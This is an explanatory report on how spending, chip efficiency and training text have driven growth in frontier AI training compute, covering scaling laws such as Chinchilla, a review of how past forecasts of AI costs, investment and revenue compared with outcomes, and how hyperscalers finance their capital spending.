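# How investment and training data have driven the growth of frontier AI, compared with what forecasters expected

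## How money, chips and text become a trained model

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. These models run chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the software agents that companies build on them. Making one takes many computer chips, the money to pay for them, and a very large body of text. Frontier developers are the companies that train models at or near the largest scale of the day. Since 2020, they have increased the computation in their largest training runs about fivefold a year, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI. How long that growth can continue depends on how money, chips and text work together in training.

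### Parameters, tokens and the two stages of training

A model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that its software multiplies and adds to turn a passage of text into a prediction. They start out random, and training adjusts them. The largest models have more than a trillion parameters.

Text enters the model as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, though the figure depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits the text. The web pages used for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words, which made 22.9 billion tokens, or a little over 0.7 words per token. Developers with different tokenizers therefore get different token counts for the same text, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026)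 points out. When a developer trains a model on the same passage twice, its tokens count twice.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model receives a stretch of writing and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training software then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the real next token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not yet follow instructions well. Developers could use so much of the public web because the next token serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to label the text.

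Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers show it example conversations, train it to give answers people prefer, and give it mathematics or programming problems where a checker can mark each attempt right or wrong. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes training separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, first on worked examples and then by trial and reward. DeepSeek then trained a single model to imitate all of them.

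### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication. Chip makers quote speeds in FLOP per second, but training compute is a plain count, like the distance on a car's odometer. Kaplan and colleagues set out a shortcut for it that researchers still use:

C ≈ 6ND

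In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates the direction in which to shift each parameter, takes about twice as many operations, adding another four.

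The shortcut gives only a rough estimate. Gopher, which DeepMind described in 2021, had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gives 5.76 × 10^23, about an eighth of which the rule misses. An error of that size hardly matters for a quantity that grows fivefold in a year. The rule leaves out the work of relating distant tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the passage. It also covers only the text that goes in during training. In post-training by trial and reward, the model must also generate the attempts that the checker marks, which takes further operations.

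### Splitting a budget between size and text

Training a large model on a little text can cost the same as training a small model on a lot of text. A developer with a fixed budget wants the combination of model size and amount of text that gives the lowest loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token.

Kaplan and colleagues recommended using additional compute mostly to make models larger. Their results implied that, with ten times the compute, developers should train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

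Hoffmann and colleagues overturned it by training more than 400 models, from under 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. In one of their three methods, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes within each. At each budget, a model of intermediate size had the lowest loss. Smaller models couldn't make good use of the text, and larger ones used up the budget after too few tokens. As the budget grew, keeping the loss as low as possible required increasing parameters and tokens in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

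Part of the disagreement arose because Kaplan and colleagues, in their earlier experiments, used the same schedule for the size of the parameter adjustments whatever the length of the run. This made training on less text look less effective than it could be. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces another part to how the teams counted parameters, since Kaplan's team left out those that represent the vocabulary and Hoffmann's team included them.

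To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla on the same compute budget as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens). On exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Training at this balance of size and text is called compute-optimal training, or the Chinchilla rule.

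The same work produced a formula for the loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The loss is the sum of a floor, a penalty for the model's finite size, and a penalty for the finite amount of training text. The floor, E, is the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove. A and B set how large the two penalties are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

The first published values for these constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, rebuilt 240 of the data points from a chart in the original paper and found that the published curve fitted them badly. That curve also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20. The fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding added to the error. The corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which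 imply a ratio of about 20.

With those values, the formula shows that Gopher had too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on. Its penalty for finite size is 0.05 and its penalty for finite text is 0.13. Chinchilla's penalties are about 0.08 each, so its total is lower.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the model sizes in the Chinchilla paper were ambiguous by as much as 15%. They refitted the formula under each reading, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter every time. The ratio does depend on the training text, and Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which higher-quality data lowered it.

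A run of 10^27 FLOP would be about twice the size of the largest known so far, which Epoch AI identifies as Grok 4 at roughly 5 × 10^26. If D is 20 times N, then C ≈ 6 × N × 20N, or 120N². Dividing 10^27 by 120 and taking the square root gives about 2.9 trillion parameters. Twenty times that is 58 trillion tokens, or some 43 trillion English words. By the loss formula, such a model's loss would be about 0.04 above the floor, compared with 0.16 for Chinchilla, but training it would take some 1,700 times as much compute. The 0.04 deserves little weight because it is a long extrapolation from experiments whose largest models had about 16 billion parameters. The more reliable finding is that each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of compute than the one before.

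Because parameters and tokens grow together in that calculation, each grows as the square root of compute. Five times the compute needs about 2.2 times the data, and a hundred times the compute needs ten times the data. Under Kaplan's older advice, a fivefold increase in compute would have needed only about 1.5 times the data, so the Chinchilla result made the supply of text a much more pressing concern. Two fivefold increases beyond the 10^27 example would require about 290 trillion tokens, close to researchers' estimate of roughly 300 trillion for all usable human text.

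### Overtrained and sparse models

Developers often depart from the Chinchilla rule on purpose. The rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but it ignores the cost of answering millions of users, which is higher for a larger model. Developers therefore train smaller models on far more text than is compute-optimal, a practice known as overtraining. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, as van Duijn and colleagues calculate. By the 6ND rule, the same compute at Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter would have trained a model of about 77 billion parameters on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

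*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) formalises this by adding the cost of running the model to the calculation. The more requests a developer expects, the smaller the best model is and the longer it should be trained. In the paper's experiments, quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, although the usual way of fitting the loss formula overstated the gain from extra text at such high ratios. Some systems also make many attempts at each question, and *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that overtraining then gives the best result for training and use combined.

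C ≈ 6ND also assumes that the model uses every parameter on every token. Many recent models are sparse mixture-of-experts models, in which much of the network is split into blocks called experts and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) notes that the formula fails for these models. The usual fix, which *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) describes, is to count only the active parameters, those used to process a given token.

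Counting only active parameters greatly lowers the compute estimate. The larger of DeepSeek's two V4 models has 1.6 trillion parameters, activates 49 billion of them per token, and trained on 33 trillion tokens. Its active parameters imply about 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and counting all its parameters would overstate that by a factor of 33. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, close to the size of the model in the 10^27 example. But according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), it uses only 16 of its 896 experts at a time, so 104 billion parameters are active. Training it on 58 trillion tokens would take less than 4% of 10^27 FLOP.

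The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter also doesn't carry over simply to sparse models. DeepSeek's model was trained on about 21 tokens for each parameter in total and about 670 for each active one, and neither ratio alone is enough to tell whether the balance was right. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) trained sparse models at several fixed compute budgets. Making them sparser lowered the best achievable loss, raised the best total number of parameters and lowered the best number of active ones. With fewer active parameters and the same compute, the number of tokens has to rise. Sparse designs therefore save compute but can increase the demand for text, as overtraining does. The 58 trillion tokens in the worked example are best read as a reference point for a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token.

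### What a dollar buys

Money enters through a simple identity:

training compute = dollars spent × computing power per dollar

Suppose, for illustration, that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful floating-point operations (FLOP) a second and costs $2 an hour to run, everything included. A dollar then buys about 7 × 10^17 FLOP, and a run of 10^27 FLOP costs about $1.4 billion. A developer who wants a larger run can spend more or wait for chips that do more per dollar.

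Training compute is the product of spending and chip performance per dollar, so their growth rates multiply. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models has risen 3.5-fold a year and that the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying these rates gives 5.2, close to the fivefold annual growth in training compute. The estimates do not all cover the same years, so the match is less exact than it appears, but they do show that most of the growth has come from spending.

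If chips did not improve, five times the compute would require five times the spending but, under the square-root rule, only 2.2 times the text. Investors can decide to supply more capital within a year, but nobody can commission another few trillion tokens of good human writing. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, judged that compute had so far been a tighter limit than text. It also found that training datasets had been growing 2.7-fold a year, faster than the square-root rule requires, and warned that high-quality human text was becoming scarce.

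## What forecasters expected and what happened

Since 2020, researchers, competitive forecasters and Wall Street analysts have predicted how much money would go into AI, and the target dates for many of those predictions have now passed. Some predictions were for the cost of a single training run, and others were for the investment of a whole industry or the revenue of a few companies. Several forecasters were nearly right about one of these measures and badly wrong about another.

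### The cost of the largest run

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known early forecast in a 2020 report on "biological anchors". She estimated when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She based her estimates of the training compute required on comparisons with biology, such as the computation in a human brain or in the whole of evolution. She then forecast how fast developers would approach that amount, based on how much they would spend on one training run, how much compute a dollar would buy, and how fast algorithmic progress would reduce the compute needed for the same performance. Her median date for transformative AI was 2050.

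Cotra expected a developer to spend $1 billion, in 2020 dollars, on a single training run by 2025. That required spending on the largest run to double about every six months, which she thought was consistent with the recent pace and with what companies like Google could afford. After 2025, she expected spending to double only every two and a half years. She guessed that a company might spend $100 billion on a final training run by 2040, and she capped the cost of any run at 1% of the largest economy's output.

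In August 2022, Cotra thought a billion-dollar training run by 2025 was "a little less likely" than before because technology shares had fallen sharply. Her revision was in the right direction, but the reason for it soon stopped applying, since technology companies were spending more than ever within two years.

While Cotra was revising her view, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were answering a similar question. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, made up of 89 experts on various catastrophic risks and 80 superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier prediction contests. Hadshar compared their answers with Cotra's in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The median superforecaster expected the largest run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. The median forecasts for 2024 and 2050 together implied that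 spending would double every 8.4 years, or grow by less than 9% a year. Participants also gave a figure that they thought had only a one-in-twenty chance of being too low, and the median of those was $70 million.

Many superforecasters arrived at their low numbers by applying a modest multiplier to the cost at the time. Some argued that training costs had stayed around $10 million for several years, or that Meta and Google were cutting spending. Others had read the Chinchilla paper, then a few months old, and thought that a shortage of text would keep models small.

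The 2024 training run to compare with these forecasts is GPT-4.5's, which probably took place between May and September. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric means of these ranges are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 per chip-hour, which give a total cost of roughly $390 million. Elsewhere, Epoch AI puts the cost of GPT-4.5's pretraining at around $200 million. By these estimates, the superforecasters' median was too low by a factor of about six to eleven, and even their one-in-twenty figure was too low by a factor of three or more.

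Many good models cost far less than the largest ones. Anthropic's comments, which Epoch AI cites, suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars in early 2025. So $35 million was a reasonable guess for a strong model of the period, but the tournament had asked about the largest model.

The best cost figure for 2025 is for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI calculated it in two ways, by pricing the chip-hours at rental rates and by adding the wear on purchased chips to the cost of electricity. Both methods gave a median of $490 million. They rely on the same estimate of how many chips xAI used and for how long, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would provide.

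Cotra's forecast of $1 billion was about twice that figure, or two and a half times after adjusting for inflation since 2020. Her more conservative forecast of $300 million was closer. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* reports that, as of July 2026, the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database still cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4. An earlier Epoch AI study projected from the cost trend that the largest runs would exceed $1 billion by 2027. If they do, Cotra's $1 billion forecast will have been about two years early.

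The superforecasters' long-range forecast was much less accurate. It implied that spending would double every 8.4 years, from $35 million in 2024 to about $300 million in 2050, but spending on Grok 4 passed that level in 2025.

Cotra's forecast was even closer for compute. In 2020 she assumed that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP and that this would double every two and a half years, reaching 4 × 10^17 by 2025. At that price, the billion dollars she expected the largest run to cost would have bought 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26. Her estimate was within a fifth of the actual figure because two errors roughly cancelled. xAI spent half as much as she expected on the largest run, but got about two and a half times as much computing for each dollar.

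She corrected only one of those errors in 2022. Her first hardware estimate had used an ageing chip and rental prices that large companies don't pay, so she raised her 2025 figure to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. The change was sensible on chip prices alone, because by 2023, as Hadshar reports, chips on sale offered more per dollar than either Cotra or the tournament had forecast for the middle of the decade. But Grok 4 achieved only about 10^18 FLOP per dollar, including the cost of hardware, networking, power and idle time. With the new hardware figure, Cotra's billion-dollar run would have used nearly eight times as much compute as Grok 4.

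### Better methods, the input almost everyone underrated

Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model in 2023, adding the effect of AI systems that speed up AI research. In 2025, John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's data and projections. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, uses Crox's report card to judge Cotra's model as well. The comparison uses effective compute, which is the physical compute in a training run multiplied by the gains from better methods. If a new method halves the compute needed for some result, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute.

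Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and the default settings of Davidson's interactive model gave about 2.5-fold. By Crox's figures, it grew 10.7-fold a year. Over five years, growth of 3.6-fold a year multiplies effective compute by about 600, while growth of 10.7-fold a year multiplies it by about 140,000.

Both forecasters' main error was underestimating algorithmic progress. They expected methods to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch AI's estimate is 3 times. Alexander judges that they were pretty close on the growth of spending and the falling price of compute. They also did not account for training runs getting longer, which increases the physical compute used in a run even if a developer buys no more chips.

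Dividing the totals by these rates shows how much each input contributed. Physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year (coincidentally the same as the forecast for effective compute), compared with the roughly 2.8-fold growth the forecasters had implied. In proportional terms, algorithmic progress accounts for roughly three quarters of the forecasting error. Crox's figure for physical compute is lower than the fivefold growth on Epoch AI's current dashboard. Using Epoch's figure makes the total error larger and reduces the algorithmic share to about 60%.

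Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which measured how much compute successive programs from 2012 to 2019 needed to match AlexNet, the breakthrough system of 2012. The requirement halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement each year. Cotra thought that progress would be slower on a broad and poorly defined goal than on a narrow benchmark that many researchers were trying to beat, so she lengthened the halving time to between two and three and a half years. This adjustment moved her estimate further from what happened. She had warned that she had spent less time on this part of her model than on any other.

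Alexander's explanation is that AlexNet was the wrong benchmark. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and by 2019 matching AlexNet was easy. Researchers still had more improvements to find at the frontier. This explanation seems right as far as it goes, but it also makes the 3-fold figure less definite than a figure for spending on chips, because measuring progress on a different task would give a different rate.

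The superforecasters, whose spending forecasts were far off, came somewhat closer here. Their median forecast implied that the compute needed for AlexNet-level image recognition would halve every 1.6 years, or about a 1.5-fold improvement a year. Their question was narrower than Cotra's, so the comparison is imperfect, but the result is evidence against the idea that they were more pessimistic about everything to do with AI.

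Davidson's model originally reached human-level AI in 2043, according to Alexander, but with Crox's updates it does so around 2030. About half of the change came from faster growth in compute and methods. The rest came from Crox's judgement that AI systems could already do a small share of AI research, which lowered the compute that the model required for the remaining research.

### Investment across the industry

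People who boldly extrapolated total investment, as distinct from the cost of one training run, have predicted it well. In June 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published an essay, *Situational Awareness*, that projected AI progress by extending straight lines on a logarithmic graph. He put worldwide AI investment at about $150 billion in 2024 and expected it to roughly double each year, reaching about $500 billion in 2026. He expected the largest training cluster to grow faster, from about 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to a million in 2026.

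A year later, investment was roughly on course with the forecast. Doubling implied about $300 billion in 2025, and Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone had announced about $320 billion of capital spending for the year. Some of that was unrelated to AI, but other companies and governments were spending too. Chip shipments were also near the forecast, at perhaps 12 to 16 million AI chips against an implied 15 to 20 million. The largest single cluster was well behind the forecast, which required about 300,000 H100-equivalents by the middle of 2025. The largest confirmed training jobs used 100,000 to 150,000.

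His 2026 figure now looks about right or somewhat low. The five big American hyperscalers are on course to spend about $800 billion this year. If two thirds of that goes to AI, they alone will spend about $530 billion on it. The two thirds is a guess, and a lower fraction would bring the total under his figure.

In April 2025, Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast*, written to accompany the scenario *AI 2027*, projected spending on AI data centres of $400 billion in 2025, $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027 (Dean, 2025). Dean estimated how many chips factories could make, given limits on packaging and memory, and multiplied that by what each would cost to install. Wall Street forecasts reached $1 trillion for 2027 more than a year later, though they cover all capital spending by the main data-centre operators.

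Analysts at banks and brokerages have a poor record of forecasting AI spending. Barron's (2026) reviewed more than a decade of their capex forecasts for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. By August 2026, analysts had raised their consensus estimates for fiscal 2027 by an average of 183% from their first estimates, compared with an average revision of 33% over the past decade. The estimate for Alphabet rose from $82 billion to $301 billion. Oracle's rose by nearly as much in percentage terms, and Microsoft's rose the least, by 78%. For each company, this was the largest upward revision in at least ten years.

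These revisions do not yet measure forecast error, because fiscal 2027 is not over and the companies could spend less than analysts now expect. For 2026, Barton's *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle*, a note from the investment firm Coatue, put the consensus at about $518 billion. That was 65% above its level at the start of the year in which he was writing, which implies a starting point of around $314 billion. According to Barron's, the hyperscalers had spent $330 billion by the middle of 2026, and analysts expected another $469 billion in the second half. If the two sources count the same companies, the forecast for 2026 has grown to about two and a half times that starting point.

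Barton describes analysts as raising their projections after each new announcement from the companies. If they were relying on the companies' own plans, their forecasts were too low partly because the companies kept exceeding those plans. In July 2026 Alphabet told investors that it might spend as much as $205 billion that year, up from an earlier ceiling of $190 billion. Its shares fell 7% the next day, so investors apparently had not expected the increase either, or at least did not like it.

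Experts outside finance have also been cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, started a monthly survey called LEAP in June 2025. Its panel includes more than 300 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry. The median expert expected global private investment in AI to double from $130 billion in 2024 to $260 billion by 2030, which is growth of about 12% a year.

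The capex figures cannot show whether that forecast was right, because private investment here means money that investors put into AI companies and excludes what hyperscalers spend on their own data centres. But if private investment grew by 42% in each of 2025 and 2026, which would be well short of a boom, it would pass $260 billion this year, four years ahead of the panel's date.

### Developers' revenue

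Revenue surprised even people who expected AI to advance very quickly. AI Digest, a website about AI trends, surveyed 421 forecasters on where the field would stand at the end of 2025. Half of them thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion. Epoch AI, which analysed the survey, reports that the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

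The written explanations do not support the idea that forecasts were low because people misread the question and predicted revenue for the whole year, which is lower than the year-end rate in a fast-growing company. Of the 33 explanations forecasters supplied, nine referred explicitly to annualised revenue, only two clearly meant the full year, and 22 were too vague to tell. In any case, anyone who multiplied the starting figure in the survey would have ended up with an annualised number.

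The survey's baseline for revenue was too low. It gave $4.7 billion, using OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by December the true total was around $6.4 billion. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct baseline gives $19.2 billion, well short of the outcome. The median forecast implied slightly faster growth, at 3.4 times the outdated figure, which would bring $6.4 billion to about $22 billion. The outdated baseline therefore accounts for at most half of the miss in proportional terms. The rest came from revenue growing about 4.8-fold in one year, which almost nobody in the survey had expected.

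Aschenbrenner predicted faster growth than the survey did. He expected a leading company's AI revenue to double every six months, reaching $10 billion a year by early 2025 and $20 billion to $40 billion by the end of it. Microsoft met the first forecast, reporting an annualised $13 billion from its AI products in January 2025. OpenAI reached $10 billion in June, a few months later than he predicted. The three developers' combined $30.4 billion in December was within his range for a single company, so he overestimated growth slightly, whereas the survey greatly underestimated it.

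### Who was surprised, and by how much

| Forecast | What it covered | Expected | Outcome so far | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Cost of largest run by 2025 | $1 billion | About $490 million | 2 times too high |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Cost of largest run by end of 2024 | $35 million | $200–390 million | 6 to 11 times too low |
| Cotra and Davidson, 2020–23 | Yearly growth in effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold | 3 times too low, each year |
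| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | AI investment in 2026 | $500 billion | About $800 billion in hyperscaler capex, not all for AI | About right or somewhat low |
| Dean, 2025 | Compute in largest run by February 2026 | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP in the largest known run | 8 times too high |
| Wall Street analysts | Hyperscaler capex in fiscal 2027 | First consensus estimates | Estimates now 183% higher on average | Nearly 3 times too low, if current estimates hold |
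| AI Digest survey, 2025 | Annualised revenue of three developers, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.9 times too low |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | Private AI investment in 2030 | $260 billion | Due in 2030 | Open |

Spending most surprised the forecasters who started from a recent figure and adjusted it cautiously. These were the superforecasters, the Wall Street analysts and, to a lesser degree, the AI Digest respondents. Cotra, Aschenbrenner and Dean, who extended a trend or worked out what companies could afford and factories could supply, came within about a factor of two on spending. Cotra did adjust cautiously when forecasting algorithmic progress, and that forecast was wrong.

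Old data explains a good part of the superforecasters' error. On a related tournament question about chip prices, one team admitted that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data. According to the team's summary, many forecasters had taken their prices from an outdated Wikipedia article. Some of them forecast worse prices for 2024 than were already available in 2022.

The information that forecasters lacked about training costs was secret. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in mid-2022, while the tournament was under way, and released it in March 2023. Dean puts its cost at around $100 million, and Nana Bianca's *Charted*, a table of estimated training costs, gives $79 million. Both figures are more than double what the median superforecaster expected for the end of 2024, so the forecast was already too low before the tournament closed.

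For the near term, the superforecasters' growth rate was about right, but they started from the wrong cost. Their forecast of $35 million by 2024 implies growth of three and a half times from a supposed current cost of $10 million. The same growth from GPT-4's cost gives $280 million to $350 million, which is within the range of estimates for GPT-4.5.

The superforecasters could not have known what GPT-4 cost, but they could have allowed for an unreleased model like it, since the tournament's rules counted unreleased models. Cotra had argued in 2020 that the largest unpublished run was probably two to eight times the size of the largest published one. Hadshar points out that the superforecasters did not mention this possibility in their explanations. Multiplying their $35 million forecast by Cotra's range gives $70 million to $280 million, which would have closed most of the gap between the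 forecast and the outcome, but not all of it.

However, hidden runs cannot explain the forecast for 2050, in which the superforecasters assumed that growth would nearly stop. The AI Digest revenue forecasts and the LEAP panel's forecast of 12% a year rest on a milder version of the same assumption. It is generally reasonable, because very high growth rates usually come down, but these forecasters expected the slowdown too early.

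Forecasts for the size of a single training run, by contrast, were too high. Cotra expected a billion-dollar run in 2025, twice the actual spending. Dean's error was larger. He projected that the leading developer would finish a run of 10^27 FLOP by May 2025 and one of 4 × 10^27 by February 2026. The largest known run is still Grok 4, at half the first figure and an eighth of the second. Both forecasters overestimated how much of a developer's computing would go into one model. Cotra estimated that a whole project might cost two to ten times as much as its final run. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, about 18 times the central estimate for GPT-4.5 and seven times the cost of the run Cotra expected a year later.

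According to Epoch AI, new training techniques for reasoning models, which appeared around September 2024, made it possible to get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. OpenAI then trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it had better uses for the money. This suggests that the overshoot reflects a change in how developers use compute rather than a shortage of cash. The overshoot may also be smaller than it appears, because developers do not publish the cost of every run. A secret run misled the superforecasters in 2022, and a billion-dollar run may already have taken place.

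Forecasters overestimated other outcomes too. The AI Digest respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. They also expected the best model to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, and it scored 80.9%. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters underestimated AI and overestimated green technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI achieved on four tests of ability, while the experts gave 24.6%.

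So the tournament's participants were not biased against new technology as such. On the 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that continued the current trend. The institute cautions that many of those questions were about things that change slowly or rarely happen, which suits such a rule. But the rule would also have worked for training costs, which change fast. The six-month doubling that researchers had measured by the time of the tournament would have given $320 million by the end of 2024, even from the mistaken base of $10 million.

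## Where the money comes from

Most of the money that buys AI chips comes from a few very profitable technology companies, which earn it from advertising, online shopping, software and cloud services. Until 2025 they could pay for their data centres out of that income and have plenty left over. In 2026 most of them could not, so more of the money now comes from lenders, new shareholders and the chip suppliers.

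AI companies pay for chips in several ways. Alphabet can buy servers with its advertising revenue. Investors can buy shares in OpenAI, which rents computing from Microsoft, which buys chips from Nvidia. A developer can also sign a ten-year contract to rent computing, and the cloud company can build the data centre now, with its own or borrowed money, and collect the rent later. Sometimes the chip supplier invests in the developer or guarantees its debts, and then part of the money comes from the same company that receives it.

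### How much the hyperscalers spend

The build-out is usually measured by capital expenditure (capex), which is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips, servers and data centres. The yearly figures below come from *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, a chart by the American fund manager Vanguard.

| Year | Hyperscaler capex | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
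| 2020 | $97 billion | |
| 2021 | $131 billion | +35% |
| 2022 | $159 billion | +21% |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% |
| 2026 | $777 billion | +87% |
| 2027 (forecast) | About $1.1 trillion | About +42% |

Vanguard does not name the companies it counts, and its 2026 figure must be partly an estimate because the year is not over. Spending dipped in 2023, then rose fivefold in three years. From 2020 to 2026 it grew by an average of 41% a year, far more slowly than the cost of training frontier models, which Epoch AI estimates has grown 3.5-fold a year. Training costs could grow that fast because they started so small. Even Grok 4's $490 million training cost was only about 0.1% of hyperscaler capex in 2025.

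Other totals for 2026 range from $720 billion to about $1 trillion, mostly because they cover different companies. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the published plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. The research firm TrendForce also counts Oracle and four Chinese companies in its forecast, reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) builds a wider estimate from the analysts' consensus for American hyperscalers. The Italian news site LaC News24 gives Bank of America's estimate for 2027 in *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

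| Source | What it covers | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft | $720–740 billion | About $1 trillion |
| Vanguard | Hyperscalers, not named | $777 billion | About $1.1 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs, citing consensus | US hyperscalers | $794 billion | |
| LaC News24, citing Bank of America | Hyperscalers, not named | | Up to $1.16 trillion |
| Telecompaper, citing TrendForce | The first four plus Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu | $957 billion | Over $1.5 trillion |
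| Goldman Sachs, own estimate | AI investment by companies worldwide | About $1 trillion | |

Goldman Sachs built its own estimate of AI investment because hyperscaler capex leaves out many companies that invest in AI and includes some unrelated spending. Its economists counted only hyperscaler spending above its 2022 level, on the view that nearly all the increase since then has gone to AI. They then added AI spending by other companies in the United States and abroad. The total was about $1 trillion worldwide, including $581 billion in the United States. Two cross-checks using company profits and official statistics gave similar totals.

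With Vanguard's figure for 2022, the same subtraction leaves about $635 billion of AI spending by the hyperscalers alone, or 80% of their capex. That is well above the $500 billion Aschenbrenner expected for the whole world in 2026.

None of the lists that name their companies includes SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI business. SpaceX plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting, *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The 2027 figure is more than any of the four largest spenders plans to invest this year, so leaving SpaceX out will matter more in 2027.

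### Cash, bonds and new shares

The hyperscalers pay first from operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before they buy equipment. In the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta brought in $498 billion and spent $496.7 billion on property and equipment, according to the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. In the same period a year earlier, they had $144 billion left over. Since then, their cash flow has grown by 24% and their investment by 93%.

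Alphabet and Meta freed some cash by stopping share buybacks. They spent more than $66 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2025 and nothing in the same months of 2026, so they have no more buybacks to cut.

The next source is borrowing. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, LaC News24 reports. Alphabet has also turned to shareholders, saying in an investor presentation that it would pay for its investments with operating cash, debt and a sale of new shares. At the time, it planned to spend about six times as much on capex in 2026 as in 2022. Finance.ua puts Alphabet's planned sale of securities at $85 billion and Meta's at $95 billion. The chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are backing Meta's sale.

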